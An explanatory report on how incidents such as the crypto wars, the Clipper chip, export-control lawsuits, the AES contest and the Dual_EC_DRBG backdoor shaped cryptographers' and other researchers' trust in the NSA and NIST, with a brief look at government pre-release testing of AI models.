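# How single incidents have shaped researchers' trust in government security partnerships

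## What do researchers and security agencies do together, and how would lost trust show?

Government security agencies and outside researchers in the United States have depended on each other since the early Cold War. The agencies need mathematicians, cryptographers (who design and break codes) and software engineers, most of whom work in universities and companies. The researchers get money, hard problems to work on and some influence over how the state protects computer systems. Several episodes have strained these partnerships. From the 1970s to the 1990s, the government tried to limit public access to strong encryption, in disputes now known as the crypto wars. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor at the National Security Agency (NSA), leaked documents on its surveillance programmes. In 2018 Google employees protested against a Pentagon contract, and the Justice Department opened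 the China Initiative, a programme of prosecutions that heavily affected scientists of Chinese descent.

People usually explain each episode by saying that the government did something and researchers stopped trusting it. That may be right, but checking it takes some groundwork, because "researchers" covers people with very different ties to the state, and because people can be angry at an agency and still take its money. The question has had new practical importance since 2026, when the NSA took a key role in testing the most capable AI models.

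### Three agencies

President Truman set up the NSA in 1952. In *Mission & Combat Support*, the agency describes its two main jobs as foreign signals intelligence, meaning the interception of other countries' communications, and cybersecurity. It is also a combat support agency inside the Department of War, the name the Pentagon now uses. The NSA protects American systems and exploits weaknesses in foreign ones. Much of the world runs the same software and encryption, so knowledge of a single flaw can serve either purpose.

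The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency in the Commerce Department, writes standards for cryptography, among other things. Federal agencies must follow the main ones on systems outside national security, but everyone else can choose whether to use them (NIST, 2016). Many do, including the financial industry, which adopted the 1977 Data Encryption Standard within a few years. NIST cannot require a foreign bank to use its standards, so it needs cryptographers to trust its work. Federal law requires NIST to consult the NSA and several other agencies, partly so that civilian standards complement those for national security systems (govinfo).

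The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a small unit of NIST that tests AI models. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became CAISI in June 2025, and was renamed again in 2026. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, titled with the newest name, lists its tasks as voluntary agreements with AI developers, unclassified tests for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or chemical weapons, and coordination with other agencies, including the intelligence agencies. It has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and no permanent head, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Two former officials said in that article that CAISI's staff had been asked to report informally to the White House, which worried critics who want its findings kept clear of politics. Reuters' *US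 AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) gives the administration's reason. An official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department and wanted CAISI's leaders closer to AI decision-makers.

### Forms of cooperation

Grants are the mildest form of partnership. The NSA has run a Mathematical Sciences Program since 1987, and in 2015 it planned to spend $4 million on research grants, student internships, conferences and sabbaticals (Bohannon, 2015, *Breach of Trust*). Other federal agencies gave mathematicians more than $400 million a year, so the NSA supplied about 1% of federal funding for the field, though its money mattered more in number theory and probability. The agency also paid $2.5 million to $4.5 million each for "lablets", cybersecurity groups inside university departments. Researchers on such grants can often publish freely. The NSA mainly benefits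 by getting to know researchers and students. Its head of human resources told Congress in 2002 that the sooner the agency met students, the better its chance of hiring them.

A sabbatical at the agency requires more of the researcher. According to NSA's *Mathematical Sciences Program Sabbaticals*, the visitor stays nine to 24 months, and the NSA pays half the salary in term and all of it in summer. The visitor must pass through a polygraph test and a background investigation, and must clear outside publications with the agency, even after leaving if the work grew out of the visit. The agency gains expertise by letting an outsider see its secrets, while the researcher gets problems that exist nowhere else but loses some freedom to talk about them.

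Researchers who help write joint standards put their reputations at stake. NIST runs open competitions for new algorithms, hosts guest researchers and publishes drafts for comment. A cryptographer who takes part can shape a system that billions of people use. If the standard later turns out to contain a backdoor (a hidden weakness that lets whoever knows a secret get past the protection), that cryptographer has helped to make it respectable. When NIST was drafting its procedures, the academic cryptographer Tanja Lange asked it, in *Comments on NISTIR 7977*, to limit itself to consulting the NSA and to stop taking the agency's input without further evaluation. In the final procedures, NIST promises not to "knowingly misrepresent or conceal security properties".

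Reporting software flaws involves less paperwork and more legal risk. Someone who finds a flaw can tell the maker, publish it, sell it or take it to a government agency. Reporting it can get the flaw fixed and earn the finder some credit. But prosecutors may treat the probing that found it as illegal access, and an agency with a dual mission may prefer to keep the flaw and use it. The agency gets early warning from a report, but loses a possible weapon each time it passes the warning on.

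With defence contracts, the employer decides whether to take part, so an engineer can distrust the Pentagon completely without the contract changing. The Pentagon's AI office supports a programme called Maven Smart System, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). Maven was also the name of the project that Google's staff opposed in 2018. The company gains revenue but may lose employees who object. The military gains tools it would struggle to build itself, but the supplier might withdraw or set conditions.

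The newest form of cooperation is pre-release testing, in which officials examine an AI model for dangerous abilities before the public gets it. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced such arrangements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. In August, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" models but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). A laboratory gains testers who know about classified threats, but it also gives its most valuable product to people whose colleagues' job is to break into computers. The government sees models before their release, and because the programme is voluntary, it relies on the companies to keep offering access.

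### Who the researchers are

Seven groups matter, and their members deal with the government at different points. The right-hand column lists where lost trust would probably show, which still has to be checked case by case.

| Group | Usual tie to the state | Where lost trust would probably show first |
|---|---|---|
| Academic cryptographers | Work on NIST standards; some grants | Hostile comments on drafts, refusal of NSA money, a turn to rival standards |
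| Mathematicians | NSA grants, sabbaticals and recruitment | Fewer applicants |
| Independent security researchers | Reports of software flaws | Flaws go straight to makers or the public |
| Engineers at technology firms | Contracts their employers sign | Petitions, transfers, resignations |
| Foreign-born scientists | Civilian federal grants; visas | Fewer grant applications, departures |
| Staff of AI laboratories | Access for government testers | Narrower or slower access |
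| Outside evaluators, who test models they did not build | Joint projects and guest posts at CAISI | Refusal of joint work |

The groups overlap, but they can react to the same news in opposite ways. After the Snowden leaks, Scientific American's *Mathematicians and Computer Scientists Shrug over the NSA Hacking* (2013) found that basic researchers were mostly at ease with the NSA, while unease was concentrated among people who work on computer security and cryptography. An average over all researchers would have hidden this difference.

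Eligibility rules left many foreign-born scientists with little cooperation with the NSA to withdraw. The agency requires sabbatical applicants and their immediate families to be US citizens. Its grants are open to permanent residents, and some of its research fellowships also accept non-citizens, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *NRC Research and Fellowship Programs*. These scientists' trust in the government therefore has to be judged mainly from civilian grants and from their decisions to stay in the United States or leave.

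### What trust is, and three ways it fails

To trust an agency is to let it affect your work or safety because you expect it to act competently and keep its word. Trust often goes with willingness to cooperate, but they are distinct. Willingness to cooperate is what researchers do, or say they would do, when the state offers a grant, a job or a joint project. An official at Carnegie Mellon University's cybersecurity centre told the journal Nature, in a 2013 article reprinted by Scientific American, that students there regarded surveillance as a policy decision and cared more about the technology. Such students might join the NSA without having any view on whether it keeps its promises. A mathematician might trust the agency entirely and never work with it because they have no grant.

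Trust can fail in at least three ways, and it's easy to run them together.

Distrust of intentions is the belief that an agency will knowingly act against you. The Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten described how it arose in 2013, after reports that the NSA had weakened an encryption standard: "There was a sense of certain lines that NSA wouldn't cross". Felten was no longer sure of that. People with this kind of distrust fear the agency because they believe it is skilled.

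Researchers who doubt an agency's competence believe that it means well but can't do the job. NIST had approved the suspect standard, and a 2014 report on the affair, quoted by Bohannon, attributed this to deference towards the NSA's "vastly superior expertise". A cryptographer could conclude from this that NIST acted in good faith and still wonder whether it was able to check what the NSA gave it. A testing body with $10 million a year and no permanent head raises similar doubts.

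People can fear punishment even from investigators they trust. A chemist born in China may think federal investigators are honest and capable on the whole, but still stop applying for federal grants because an error on a disclosure form could end in court. Giving up lawful activity out of such fear is called a chilling effect. Officials feel it too. The two who spoke about CAISI asked for anonymity to protect current staff from repercussions.

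The remedies differ accordingly. A larger budget might settle doubts about competence and would do nothing for the chemist. (How trust breaks and mends in general is a subject with its own theories and disputes.)

### A ladder of evidence

Some signs of lost trust require more personal sacrifice than others, and those are harder to fake. Signing an open letter requires the least. In October 2013, 47 technologists wrote to the director of a group that President Obama had set up to review the NSA. A letter like that shows what the signatories object to and how many were ready to say so in public, but not what everyone else thought, since nobody knows how many people saw it and declined to sign. Protesting is also different from withdrawing. The 47 complained that the review group included no independent technologists, which is a request for more involvement.

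Surveys address the first weakness by asking a defined group. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports a survey in which machine-learning researchers each rated five randomly chosen institutions from 0 (no trust at all) to 3 (a great deal). The United Nations scored 1.74 among researchers and 1.06 among the US public on a similar scale. The survey team merged the NSA, the FBI and the CIA into one score because the answers were so alike. The three agencies have different histories, so these similar answers are a reason to be careful about tying opinion to a single incident. The question also covered only trust to shape AI in the public interest, not willingness to accept an NSA grant, and a single survey has no earlier results to compare with.

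Grant records are the first of these measures to track what people do. Papers normally acknowledge their funders, so Bohannon could search Google Scholar for NSA grant codes, and found more than 500 such papers in 2013. Papers appear years after the award, however, so that figure mostly reflects decisions from before the leaks. By 2024, according to NSA's *Mathematical Sciences Program*, the agency was funding no new standard research grants "for continuing budgetary reasons". Any resulting decline in papers would not reflect researchers' choices. The programme also turns away proposals on cryptography, to avoid seeming to endorse particular approaches, so cryptographers, who had the strongest grievance against the NSA, could not show it by ceasing to apply. The number of applications from eligible researchers would be a better measure.

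Job choices have greater consequences for researchers because they shape a career. The American Mathematical Society's Washington director estimated in 2013 that the NSA hired 30 to 40 mathematicians a year. If hiring varied by chance alone around an average of 35, the total would typically differ from that average by about six, so a drop would stand out only if it reached roughly a third. Lost trust might not reduce hiring at all, because an agency with more good applicants than posts can fill every post even if many people who once would have applied stay away. Counts of applications and refused offers would be better evidence, but Bohannon could not verify even the total number of mathematicians at the agency.

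Emigration is the most drastic response. Few researchers would move a family and a laboratory just to protest, so a rise in departures is a serious sign that something has changed, but it is weak evidence of what. Scientists also move because of salaries, visas, ageing parents and generous offers from foreign universities, and someone who leaves three years after an arrest may have been planning the move before it. Emigration figures also leave out everyone who stayed and quietly dropped a collaboration.

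### The test for each case

Before an incident is credited or blamed for a change, it has to be clear what changed, for whom, compared with whom, and for how long. Bohannon's count of NSA-supported papers shows why. Output grew through the Cold War, fell between 1999 and 2002, then rose steeply after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The count measures published papers, which are only indirect evidence of what anyone thought of the NSA, and it mostly covers mathematicians in a few subfields. The natural comparison is with mathematicians who had other federal funding over the same years, because a fall in both groups would point to a cause wider than the NSA. The dip lasted about three years. If Snowden's leaks had come in 1999, the same dip would have looked like good evidence that mathematicians were withdrawing from work with the agency.

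## How did the crypto wars set academic cryptographers against the NSA?

Academic cryptography barely existed in the United States before the mid-1970s, so the NSA had hardly anyone outside government to clash with. In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published "New Directions in Cryptography", which showed how two people who have never met can agree on a secret key even if someone is tapping their line. Most secure web traffic still relies on ideas from that paper.

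The NSA already knew the Stanford researchers' method. According to the Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*, a British government cryptographer had described it in a top-secret paper in 1974, and in October 1976 an NSA official wrote an internal damage assessment of its open publication. The Stanford researchers had worked without access to secret material, but Hellman recalls that people in the intelligence community wanted such papers to be "born classified".

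### The 56-bit key

By then academic cryptographers and the NSA were arguing about a cipher for banks and government offices. In 1973 the National Bureau of Standards, which became NIST in 1988, asked for designs. According to Kostyuk and Landau's *Dueling over Dual_EC_DRBG* (2022), the bureau had no cryptographer on its staff, so the NSA evaluated the entries. IBM's design became the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977, with a 56-bit key instead of the 64-bit key IBM had wanted.

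A key is a string of ones and zeros, so each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. An attacker who can't find a flaw in a cipher can still try every key, which cryptographers call a brute-force search. There are 2^56, or about 72 quadrillion, possible 56-bit keys, and 2^8 = 256 times as many 64-bit keys. A machine that could try all the 56-bit keys in one day would need more than eight months for the 64-bit ones.

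At a workshop in 1976, one scientist predicted that by 1990 a $72 million machine could search for a DES key in one day, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard* (1978). Most people there expected a search to take between six months and ten years. Computing got cheaper, and in 1998 a civil-liberties group and two companies built a machine for $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours. At the same speed, an equivalent search of 64-bit keys would have taken about 20 months. If the cost of computing halves every 18 months, eight more bits delay a search at the same cost by about 12 years.

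Hellman and Diffie suspected that the NSA wanted a key short enough for its own machines to search. The Senate committee's staff found that the agency had "convinced IBM that a reduced key size was sufficient" but had not tampered with the design. In a 1979 speech, Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, called the accusation that the agency had weakened the standard "totally false". An internal NSA history, declassified decades later, contradicts him. *Keeping Secrets* (Stanford Magazine, 2014) recounts that the agency had asked for 48 bits and settled for 56. *Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard* (Smid, 2021) reports that the bureau's own workshop had concluded that 48 bits would be unacceptable, 56 acceptable and 64 better.

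Inman has since said that the agency wanted encryption good enough to protect people and companies from competitors, but not from a country that made a serious effort to break it. An NSA mathematician who helped evaluate DES gave a different account to an audience in 2011. He said the cipher was for American banks and government offices and "had to be as good as advertised", and that nobody on the evaluation teams expected it to last as long as it did (Route Fifty, *NSA reveals its secret*, 2011). Both accounts can be true if the agency wanted the strongest possible cipher for the key length it had pushed for.

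The critics also feared a backdoor in the S-boxes, the lookup tables at the heart of DES, because IBM, at the NSA's request, would not fully explain how it had chosen them. The critics were wrong about this. Around 1990 academic researchers published differential cryptanalysis, a powerful new method of attack, and found that DES resisted it unusually well. IBM's Don Coppersmith later confirmed that the designers had known of the method and had chosen the tables to defeat it. The NSA had wanted to keep the method secret, but outsiders could not tell that apart from hiding a backdoor.

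### A letter, two patents and two grants

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) about its upcoming symposium at Cornell University. He warned that the symposium's papers on encryption might break the arms-export rules, which treated cryptographic equipment and technical data as munitions. Meyer gave only his home address, but reporters at Science discovered that he worked for the NSA.

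After the letter, Stanford's lawyer told Hellman that publishing was legal, that the university would defend him if prosecutors disagreed, and that "we can't go to jail for you". The lawyer also advised against having Hellman's two doctoral students present their own papers, because the university might find it harder to justify paying their legal bills. In October Hellman presented the papers for them while they stood beside him on stage. The government took no action.

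The Senate committee's staff concluded that no NSA official had prompted Meyer to write, and Inman, who became director on the day of the letter, has said the same. But Meyer had been arguing inside the agency for using the export rules against academic papers, so researchers had some reason to suspect a policy behind the letter. The staff also found no government harassment of scientists, but thought the rules were so vague that the uncertainty discouraged scholarship.

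George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, applied for a patent on an encryption device in October 1977 and received a secrecy order threatening two years in prison if he disclosed how it worked. Three engineers in Seattle got a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler. The government withdrew both orders in 1978 after protests. In 1980 Inman objected to research proposals that Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, two of the inventors of the RSA encryption system, had sent to the National Science Foundation. The NSA itself offered to discuss funding the work, but Adleman feared that his results would be classified. The foundation still funded his research, on condition that he hold back potentially classifiable results for up to 60 days while officials reviewed them.

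Rivest's university, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), one of the main centres of the new field, objected to that condition and resented being made to cooperate with the agency. According to *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982), MIT considered the clause unnecessary because it already sent all its cryptography results to the NSA whenever it sent them out for technical comment.

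### Inman's offer

Wallerstein sets out the agency's serious reasons to worry about open publication. Foreign governments could adopt ciphers that the NSA could not break, or learn that their existing ones were weak and replace them. Published work might also help them attack American codes, some of which ran on equipment from soon after the Second World War. Much of the agency's foreign intelligence depended on other countries unknowingly using weak encryption. Officials could hardly prove this in public, since naming the weak codes would have ended their usefulness to the agency.

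Inman first had his staff draft a bill that would have let a new board restrict sensitive cryptographic material for up to five years, with prison for violators. It made no progress in Congress. He also went to California to talk to the researchers. The conversation at Berkeley was going badly until the university's vice chancellor asked the faculty what they would do if Inman were telling the truth. They then moved from arguing about his motives to discussing possible arrangements. In January 1979, Inman gave the first public speech by an NSA director. He warned that uncontrolled publication could do serious damage, asked for a dialogue, and did not rule out restrictions in extreme cases.

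The American Council on Education then set up the Public Cryptography Study Group, whose nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists and the NSA's general counsel. They rejected compulsory review, partly because they could not judge how much secrecy the country needed. None had sought a security clearance, so they had to accept the agency's account of the danger as a working assumption. They proposed that authors voluntarily send manuscripts to the NSA when they submitted them to a journal. The agency could ask for changes or delay, giving reasons where it could. An author who disagreed could go to a committee with two members chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser, and could ignore the outcome.

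Only Davida dissented. He doubted that anyone could separate basic research from knowledge useful in real systems, and he thought a voluntary scheme could be the first step towards a compulsory one. Hellman, who had led the campaign against the 56-bit key, voted in favour.

By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers this way. It saw security problems in two, and both were resolved to everyone's satisfaction. Wallerstein estimates that the field had a few dozen researchers publishing fewer than 100 papers a year, so 46 in a year or two is a large share, perhaps a third or more. But many of them may have been routine submissions from MIT, and nobody published a list of those who declined, so the count doesn't show how many researchers stayed out on principle. The NSA had doubts too, because a journal's reviewers might read about a radical breakthrough before NSA staff did.

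The scheme lasted about a decade. Inman told Stanford Magazine that it "fell apart" as the uses of cryptography multiplied. When the NSA started a programme of research grants, Hellman was among the first to apply. He and Inman later became friends, and Hellman has said that during the dispute he listened to his ego instead of asking what was right, though he thinks he would still have done most of what he did. Academic cryptographers do not seem to have broken with the NSA, since Hellman, its most prominent critic in 1977, had submitted to its review and applied for its money within a few years.

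### Who controlled NIST?

The relationship got worse in the 1990s, and by then the quarrel also involved NIST, the civilian standards body. President Reagan had ordered protection for "sensitive, but unclassified" information, which some in Congress saw as intruding on their territory. Congress then passed the Computer Security Act of 1987, which made NIST responsible for security standards on unclassified federal systems, with "technical advice and assistance" from the NSA.

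A memorandum that NIST and the NSA signed in 1989 gave the NSA back some of its influence. It created a working group with three members from each agency, and either side could take disputes to the Secretaries of Commerce and Defense. Kostyuk and Landau argue that Defense would nearly always have won. NIST also had far less money and expertise than the NSA. The NSA filled its main seat with someone from signals intelligence, although the memorandum had assigned the role to the official in charge of protecting information.

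The longest dispute in the joint NIST-NSA group was over a standard for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. NIST's members wanted RSA, which industry already used. The NSA's members opposed it, and many people suspected this was because RSA could also encrypt data. NIST's leadership overruled its own staff. Most of the dispute stayed hidden until campaigners obtained heavily censored documents. Banisar (1993), writing for Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, quoted a January 1990 report in which NIST admitted that the search for a public algorithm had "not been successful". Before the documents came out, cryptographers had little way of knowing that NIST's technical staff had been on their side, and many outsiders still didn't know it when NIST approved the NSA-backed signature standard in 1994.

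The two communities had also drifted apart intellectually. An NSA cryptographer who attended the Eurocrypt conference in 1992 wrote in an internal newsletter that "there was almost nothing at Eurocrypt to interest us (this is good news!)". The computer scientist Scott Aaronson warns in *What does the NSA think of academic cryptographers?* against reading the remark as agency policy, since it was one opinionated person amusing his colleagues. It is still rare evidence that someone at the agency was pleased when academics worked on other things.

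### The Clipper chip

On 16 April 1993 the White House announced a plan to give the public strong encryption that the government could open with a court order. The hardware was the Clipper chip, which would go into telephones and similar devices. It worked like this:

1. Two telephones fitted with the chip agreed on a new 80-bit key for each call.
2. The chips encrypted the call with Skipjack, a cipher that the NSA had designed and kept classified.
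3. Each chip also sent a short block of data containing the call's key, locked under a second key unique to that chip. The block carried the chip's serial number and a 16-bit checksum, a number that let the receiver check that the block was genuine.
4. The receiving chip refused to decrypt anything if the checksum was wrong.
5. Two government agencies each held half of every chip's unique key. One half was useless without the other.
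6. Investigators with a court order read the serial number, fetched both halves, rebuilt the chip's key, unlocked the call's key and listened.

The government was responding to law enforcement's reasonable fear that good encryption would make court-approved telephone taps worthless. It also tried to answer the objection to a secret cipher by letting five outside experts examine Skipjack. They found no significant risk that anyone could break it by a shortcut. But Smid, who worked on cryptography at NIST throughout this period, writes that few people changed their minds.

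The experts had assessed how well the cipher was designed, but much of the opposition was about the government's intentions. An excellent cipher could still come with a built-in way for the state to read everything. Companies also had a commercial objection, because foreign customers were unlikely to buy equipment whose keys were held in Washington. When NIST asked for comments on making the system a federal standard, it received 320, of which two were favourable. This was not a poll of cryptographers, since people who write to the government about a draft standard mostly have a complaint. But supporters were also free to comment, and almost none did.

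NIST approved the standard in February 1994 anyway. This probably hurt its reputation more than the proposal had, because it made the consultation look like a formality.

Later that year Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found that a user could generate random data blocks until the receiving chip accepted one, because the 16-bit checksum had only 65,536 possible values. This took less than an hour on the hardware he tested, which made the method awkward for live telephone calls but practical for stored messages. It left the Skipjack encryption intact while making the access block useless to investigators. Smid wonders whether a larger community would have caught the flaw at the design stage. Demand for the chips stayed low, and the government had virtually abandoned the scheme by 2001.

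### Export controls in court

While Clipper failed at home, the arms rules still governed exported encryption. American companies generally had to cut the effective key length of exported DES products from 56 bits to 40, which left 1/65,536 as many possible keys. The 1998 machine that took 56 hours to find its DES key could have done a comparable search in about three seconds.

The export rules put individuals at legal risk. Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released a free encryption program, Pretty Good Privacy, in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal investigators spent about three years considering whether he had illegally exported munitions, then dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. In the meantime, MIT Press had printed the program's entire source code as a book, which anyone could legally send overseas, scan and run.

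Daniel Bernstein was a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley when he asked the State Department whether he could publish an encryption method he had devised. Officials told him that it was a munition and that he would need a licence. In 1995 he sued, arguing that source code is speech and that requiring a licence to publish it amounted to censorship in advance. A federal judge agreed, and in 1999 a panel of the appeals court upheld the ruling by two votes to one. The court then withdrew the panel's decision so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before they did, so *Bernstein v. United States* never produced a binding precedent at that level. Bernstein became a leading academic cryptographer and one of the most persistent critics of the NSA's role in standards. His distrust may predate his dealings with the State Department, since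 he was willing to sue the government while still a student.

The controls hampered researchers as well as companies. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) cites an earlier academy review, which concluded that "security through secrecy" would chill science and leave the country less secure in the end.

The government greatly loosened the rules in 2000, only partly because it had lost arguments with professors. Foreign governments were using better encryption, and fibre-optic cables were harder to tap than radio links. A retired CIA officer said in 1999 that these two developments were "kicking Fort Meade in the nuts", referring to the NSA's headquarters. Bills to end the controls were also gaining support in Congress. Kostyuk and Landau describe a bargain in which the NSA gave up the stricter controls and Congress funded its new priority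 of breaking into computer networks.

### The contest for a new standard

By 1997 DES was near the end of its useful life, and NIST had to find a successor while people still remembered Clipper well. Smid, who ran the project, writes that a cipher designed, evaluated and proposed by the government would have been hard to get accepted. So NIST announced a contest for an Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), open to anyone in the world. NIST had no money to fund outside research and offered no prize beyond the honour of winning.

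The first workshop, at NIST in April 1997, drew 73 people but few academics. Smid's explanation is that cryptographers' interests and travel budgets did not usually extend to government workshops. NIST held the later meetings next to the field's own conferences, and about 200 people came to the one in California in 1998, 180 to Rome in 1999 and 230 to New York in 2000. The increase after the change of venue suggests that distrust alone had not kept academics away. But by then NIST had also published its rules and accepted the first workshop's advice on key sizes, and some of the newcomers may have been waiting to see whether it would.

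NIST opened up nearly everything that had been secret in the 1970s. It invited comments on the criteria before fixing them. The key lengths of 128, 192 and 256 bits came out of public discussion, which removed the oldest grievance. Every entrant had to supply a full specification, working code and an analysis of known attacks. NIST posted the comments it received and published reports explaining its choices. Even the NSA's study of the finalists' hardware performance became public in May 2000, according to NIST's project page.

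Fifteen complete entries arrived, by Smid's count from ten countries, and the entrants tried to break one another's. Cryptographers attacked the German entry almost as soon as its designers presented it. Suspicion is useful in this kind of contest, because a researcher who doubts a design can prove the flaw by publishing an attack, and gain some credit for it. Researchers would not need to trust NIST's judgment of a cipher if their rivals had spent two years trying to break it.

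The rules allowed the NSA to enter the contest, and Smid's team at NIST dreaded that it would. If the NSA won, cryptographers abroad would think the contest was a sham. If it lost, its staff might be angry and embarrassed. The NSA chose not to submit a cipher. Smid describes NIST's worries but gives no reason from the NSA itself, though its staff could have foreseen the same two bad outcomes. NIST also asked what would happen if the NSA found a classified weakness in an entry, since NIST might then have to reject a cipher without saying why. The two agencies discussed this, found no good answer and went ahead, and the situation never arose. It probably helped that in September 1997 Brian Snow, from the side of the NSA that protects communications, became co-chair of the joint working group.

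In October 2000 NIST chose Rijndael, designed by the Belgians Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen. Some in Europe had predicted that IBM would win because it was American and had worked with NIST on DES. Rijndael was also popular with the people who had tested the candidates. In an informal poll at the Rome meeting, 77 of them wanted it among the finalists and one did not. When NIST asked the finalists' designers which rival they would choose, the other four teams all named Rijndael, provided it used more rounds of scrambling.

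Kostyuk and Landau conclude that NIST's openness won over cryptographers who had suspected the NSA of working behind the scenes. The turnout and the quality of the entries in the AES contest support that conclusion about NIST. The contest is much weaker evidence of trust in the NSA, because it was designed so that nobody had to rely on the agency's word. In 2003 the NSA approved the winning Belgian cipher for protecting classified American information. But NIST did not run contests for every standard, and within a few years it was considering a random-number generator that the NSA had put forward.

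## What did the NSA backdoor in a NIST standard do to cryptographers' cooperation?

NIST included the Dual Elliptic Curve Deterministic Random Bit Generator (Dual_EC_DRBG) in a standard in 2006. In 2013, leaked NSA documents persuaded cryptographers that the NSA had given it a backdoor. They were angry with both the NSA and NIST, but within a few years they were working with NIST again.

Software builds encryption keys out of random numbers, which computers are bad at producing. A computer collects a little physical unpredictability from its hardware and feeds it to a generator, a public formula that stretches it into as many random-looking numbers as programs need. The formula adds no randomness. At any moment the generator holds a secret number, its state, and anyone who learns the state can compute every later number. Some of the output becomes secret keys, and some crosses the network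 in the open because protocols use it as one-time labels. A sound generator therefore has to make it practically impossible to work out the state from an output.

### Two points and a secret number

Dual_EC_DRBG does its arithmetic on an elliptic curve, which is a set of points with a rule for adding any two of them to get a third. Adding a point P to itself s times gives a point written sP. A computer can do this quickly even when s is enormous, but nobody knows a practical way to find s from P and sP. The standard lists two points, P and Q, for everyone to use. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015), in *Dual EC*, describe the procedure on the 256-bit curve:

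1. The generator holds a secret state s.
2. It computes the point sQ, takes the first of the point's two coordinates, drops the top 16 bits and hands out the other 240 as random bits.
3. It computes the point sP and takes the first coordinate as its new state.
4. It returns to step 2 when the program wants more bits.

Because the number of points on the curve is prime, P = dQ for some number d. Someone who knows d can rebuild the point sQ from an output and multiply it by d. The result is d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP, which is the point the generator uses in step 3. Its first coordinate is the next state.

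Whoever chooses the points can easily know d. *Dual EC DRBG*, a page on the Project Bullrun website that Bernstein, Lange and others wrote about the affair, explains how. The designer starts with P, picks a secret number e, publishes Q = eP, and calculates d from e. An honest designer might do the same and throw e away, but outsiders cannot check.

The same trick works with ordinary whole numbers, so a reader can check it with a calculator. This version keeps only remainders after division by 23, and it raises a number to the power s instead of adding a point to itself s times. Let Q be 5. The designer secretly picks d = 3, computes 5^3 = 125, and publishes the remainder, P = 10. Suppose the generator starts with the state 7.

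| State s | Output (remainder of 5^s) | Next state (remainder of 10^s) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 17 | 14 |
| 14 | 13 | 12 |
| 12 | 18 | 13 |

The designer sees only the first output, 17, and cubes it. 17^3 is 4,913, which leaves a remainder of 14 when divided by 23, and 14 is the generator's next state. From that state the designer can calculate every later output, starting with 13 and 18. This works because 17 is the remainder of 5^7, so cubing it gives the same remainder as 5^21. The generator gets its next state from 10^7, which also has the remainder of 5^21 because 10 is the remainder of 5^3. Anyone could find the exponent 3 here by trying 1, 2 and 3, but on the real curve d can be 78 digits long.

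The real attack takes a little more work because step 2 throws away 16 bits. The attacker tries all 65,536 ways of filling them in, discards about half because they don't give a point on the curve, and tests the rest against the next output.

Richard George, a former technical director of the NSA's defensive branch, said in May 2014 that he had challenged critics to generate their own points and show that the attack worked in real life. "No one has done it yet," he added. But a team including Bernstein had posted such a demonstration that April. Nobody outside the NSA knows d, the secret number relating the standard's points, so the team put points with a known d into four software libraries for secure web connections and attacked them with a 16-processor cluster. The attack broke the C version of RSA Security's BSAFE library within about two and a half seconds. Microsoft's library took between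 one and three hours at worst. A bug in the free OpenSSL library stopped the generator from running at all, so probably nobody had used it there.

NIST revised the generator in March 2007 in a way that helped an attacker. The attack often failed against the 2006 version when programs mixed extra input, such as the time, into the state. The revised version updated the state once more after each request, which made the attack work again. The official reason was to protect the most recent random number if somebody stole the state. Bernstein and colleagues point out that a simpler and faster change would have given the same protection without making the attack work again. They were already critics of the NSA, but anyone can check their mathematics.

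### How it became a standard

The NSA first took the generator, Dual_EC_DRBG, to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private body, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Kostyuk and Landau think it chose this route to avoid academics, since few universities can afford ANSI membership and only national bodies can join ISO. In 2003 ISO had a draft standard for random numbers that did not include the generator, and 19 of the 24 voting countries had approved it. The United States objected to the whole document and attached a 153-page replacement that included the generator and its two points. ISO included the generator in its 2005 standard.

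NIST worked largely from the ANSI text. In October 2004 John Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer and co-author of its standard, emailed Don Johnson to ask where Q came from. Johnson worked in industry and had presented the generator at a NIST workshop. He replied that Q was in essence the public key for "some random private key". That private key is the secret number that opens the backdoor. He added that there was another, standard way to produce Q, but that the NSA had "kyboshed this idea" and he could not discuss it publicly. Kelsey wrote in 2014 that he hadn't recognized the significance of the reply at the time.

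By Kelsey's account, Niels Ferguson of Microsoft told the ANSI group about the possible backdoor in 2005. The NSA answered that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way", that it wanted government certification for devices already using them, and that other users could reasonably generate their own. Two people at Certicom, a Canadian company, had already found the possible backdoor by January of that year, but they apparently said nothing to the group, and Certicom applied for a patent.

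NIST published instructions for generating new points, but it advised against following them and denied certification to any product that did. A company selling certified products with this generator therefore had to use the NSA's points. The certification rule came from an earlier draft, so the contradiction may not have been planned. NIST could have recommended a new Q and allowed the old one for the NSA's devices.

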